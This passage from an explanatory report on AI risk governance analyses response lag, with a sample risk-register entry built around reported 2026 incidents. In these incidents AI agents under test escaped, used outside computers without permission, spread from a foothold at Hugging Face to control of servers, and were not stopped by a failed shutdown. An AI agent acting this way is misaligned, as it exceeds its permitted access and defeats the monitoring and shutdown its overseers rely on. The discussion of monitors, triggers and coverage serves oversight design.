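| Less urgent | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor for years and adjust early |

The grid helps show where shortening the lag would do the most good. AI voice fraud is urgent, but each case affects few people, so platforms and banks need to pass on reports quickly. A system that could cause widespread and permanent damage needs most of its safeguards before release, because a fast response afterwards might still be too late.

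The grid's main weakness is the assumption, in its lower right corner, that slow harm leaves a long time to intervene. An official using it in 1906 would probably have put asbestos there and recommended monitoring. But each year of exposure was already causing diseases that would appear decades later. An analyst should therefore judge urgency by how fast people are becoming exposed to permanent harm, even if few have fallen ill yet. The World Internet Conference sets no numerical thresholds for either dimension and expects hazards to move around the grid as evidence and safeguards change.

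A response can also create risk. For its sixth assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, used a definition that includes risks from both climate change and human responses to it. Those responses may fail to achieve their purpose or harm something else. For example, planting trees on natural grassland to store carbon can destroy the habitat of species that live there.

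Lateness is one of several ways a response to AI risk can go wrong. A rule can also be ineffective, or it can keep a useful medical AI system from patients. An organisation that records only its delays will tend to favour speed over quality, so it should also record the harm that acting on a false alarm would cause.

### A register entry for an escaping agent

Many organisations keep a risk register, a list of hazards with the person responsible for each. The entry below covers AI agents that a company is testing. Its record of past delay comes from OpenAI's escape of 20 September 2026, and the last column shows which numbers are invented.

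| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An agent under test uses outside computers without permission | Happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 |
| Clock start | The agent's first unauthorised connection, according to the network log | Proposed definition |
| Clock end | A person confirms that the run has stopped and that the agent's access keys no longer work | Proposed definition |
| Current lag | Up to 2 hours 45 minutes | OpenAI's escape of 20 September |
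| Tolerable lag | 30 minutes | Invented |
| Trigger | One alert about an unauthorised connection, or five minutes without a signal from the monitoring system | Invented |
| Owner | The engineer on duty must stop the run and needs no permission; the head of security answers for missed limits | Proposed rule |
| Coverage | Monitoring covers 80% of test runs | Invented |
| Cost of a false alarm | $20,000 in lost computing and staff time | Invented |

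The company would set the tolerable lag by working backwards from the harm, as carmakers do for electronic faults. In July, OpenAI's agents took about a day to go from a first foothold at Hugging Face to control of several groups of servers. A thirty-minute limit is roughly a fiftieth of that time, which leaves some margin for faster agents. The company would need to recalculate the limit for every new model.

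Dividing the limit by stage shows which stage to improve. The company might allow 15 minutes for the alert, 5 for acknowledging it and 10 for stopping the run. OpenAI's alert and its acknowledgement in September would both have met those limits. Almost all the excess came from the failed shutdown, so spending money on a faster alarm would have been wasteful.

Coverage matters even more in this example. Suppose the company meets its 30-minute limit in the 80% of runs it monitors, and escapes in the other runs go unnoticed for eight days, about as long as OpenAI took in July. If escapes are equally likely in both groups, the average lag is 39 hours. Halving the response time in the monitored runs would reduce this average by only 12 minutes, while monitoring 95% of runs would reduce it to about 10 hours.

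The cost of false alarms determines how sensitive the trigger should be. If the company has 50 alerts a year and 48 are false, stopping every run wastes $960,000. That is worthwhile only if stopping each of the two real escapes prevents at least $480,000 of damage. The company could instead cut an agent's internet connection first, at an invented cost of $1,000, and stop the run only if the log confirms an escape. The trigger would then be justified if it prevented $24,000 of damage per escape. An agent could still damage the company's own computers during the check, so the cheaper step needs a short time limit too.

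This entry covers only the company. A government needs its own entry for the same hazard, with a separate owner and a clock that starts when officials learn of an escape. For the July break-in, the US government's clock could start on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its involvement. Under Liu's test, neither the August framework nor the September accord would have stopped that clock.

### Objections to treating lag as a risk

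In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, one expert put the chance of catastrophic harm from governance failure at 40%, partly because such failure leads to racing and unsafe deployment. The expert gave the secret development of autonomous weapons as an example. But the survey has separate categories for competition and weapons, so adding up the estimates would count the same deaths several times. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to combine the survey's 24 probabilities into one.

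A register avoids double counting if it records lag as a field in each hazard's entry rather than as a separate hazard. For the hypothetical product with 101 injuries, the entry would record that delay caused 87 of them, and the register would not count those 87 again elsewhere. The company or government could then sort the entries by owner to find institutions that respond late to many hazards.

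**Gamed measures.** A company that has to respond within 30 minutes of a "verified" escape can take a week to verify it. A warehouse operator can divide one site into two on paper so that neither crosses a threshold. Liu expects this and recommends automatic records that auditors can inspect, outside checks, and thresholds that change from time to time. Starting the clock from a network log, as in the entry above, also removes one opportunity to cheat, provided the employees being measured cannot edit the log.

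Organisations that report problems openly can look worse than those that hide them. An international monitor that collects media reports recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025, but the World Internet Conference, which cites these figures, cautions that more records do not necessarily mean more incidents. Similarly, a regulator that improves its reporting system will discover old problems and seem to become slower to respond. Publishing the system's coverage alongside the lag helps readers recognise this, but a minister who wants good headlines may still prefer not to look for problems.

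Officials facing a deadline may rush out a poor rule or open a review they don't intend to finish. Such a review would pass Liu's test. The deadline should therefore require a decision with published reasons, and "no action for now" should be acceptable if it comes with a date for reconsideration. Some officials would choose that option every time, but their reasons would at least be on record when the next incident occurred, unlike GM's when it classed its stalling cars as an annoyance.

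Officials can also separate the urgent part of a response from the difficult part. Pausing a test takes minutes and is easy to reverse, whereas deciding what all AI companies must do may take a year. A short deadline makes sense for the pause but would probably make the industry-wide rules worse.

There is no agreed limit on how much response lag is tolerable. Neither Liu nor the World Internet Conference offers a tested limit, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no threshold for adequate control. The 10% that MIT calls intolerable is a probability, and converting it into a number of days requires knowing how fast the danger grows.

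Disagreement over the limit often matters less for fast hazards. One expert might allow 10 minutes to stop an escaped agent and another an hour, but a lag of more than two hours fails both limits, so the company can start repairing its shutdown system before they agree. The objection is much stronger for gradual harms. How long workers should wait for help after a robot reduces their hours depends on what a society thinks it owes them, which can't be calculated by engineers. A legislature has to choose a limit, as health officials chose seven days for detecting an outbreak, and revise it if it proves useless.

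**No one owns the response when the institution would have to report itself.** This is the hardest problem to solve. The surveyed experts thought that ordinary users and the public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, while the developers of general-purpose models and governments were the most responsible for addressing them. The organisations that control the response time therefore suffer least when it is too long. One expert said that if governance fails, governance bodies "likely are not directly hurt". Another disagreed about developers, arguing that each company's employees are also in danger from other companies' recklessness.

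The best remedy is to let someone else set the date from which the lag is measured. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in three days before OpenAI began investigating, so a victim's report could have set that date. Employees could report directly to a regulator, as Ed Pierson might have done about Boeing's factory if he had expected the regulator to listen. Governments can have an independent body time their own agencies, as GAO did when it measured how long American workplace safety rules took.

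Few countries have the means to do this for AI. The World Internet Conference examined public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. An outside body that tracks delays also cannot force a legislature to act, because only the legislature and voters can set its deadlines. GAO could show that OSHA's rules took almost eight years on average, but only Congress could give OSHA more money or simpler procedures.
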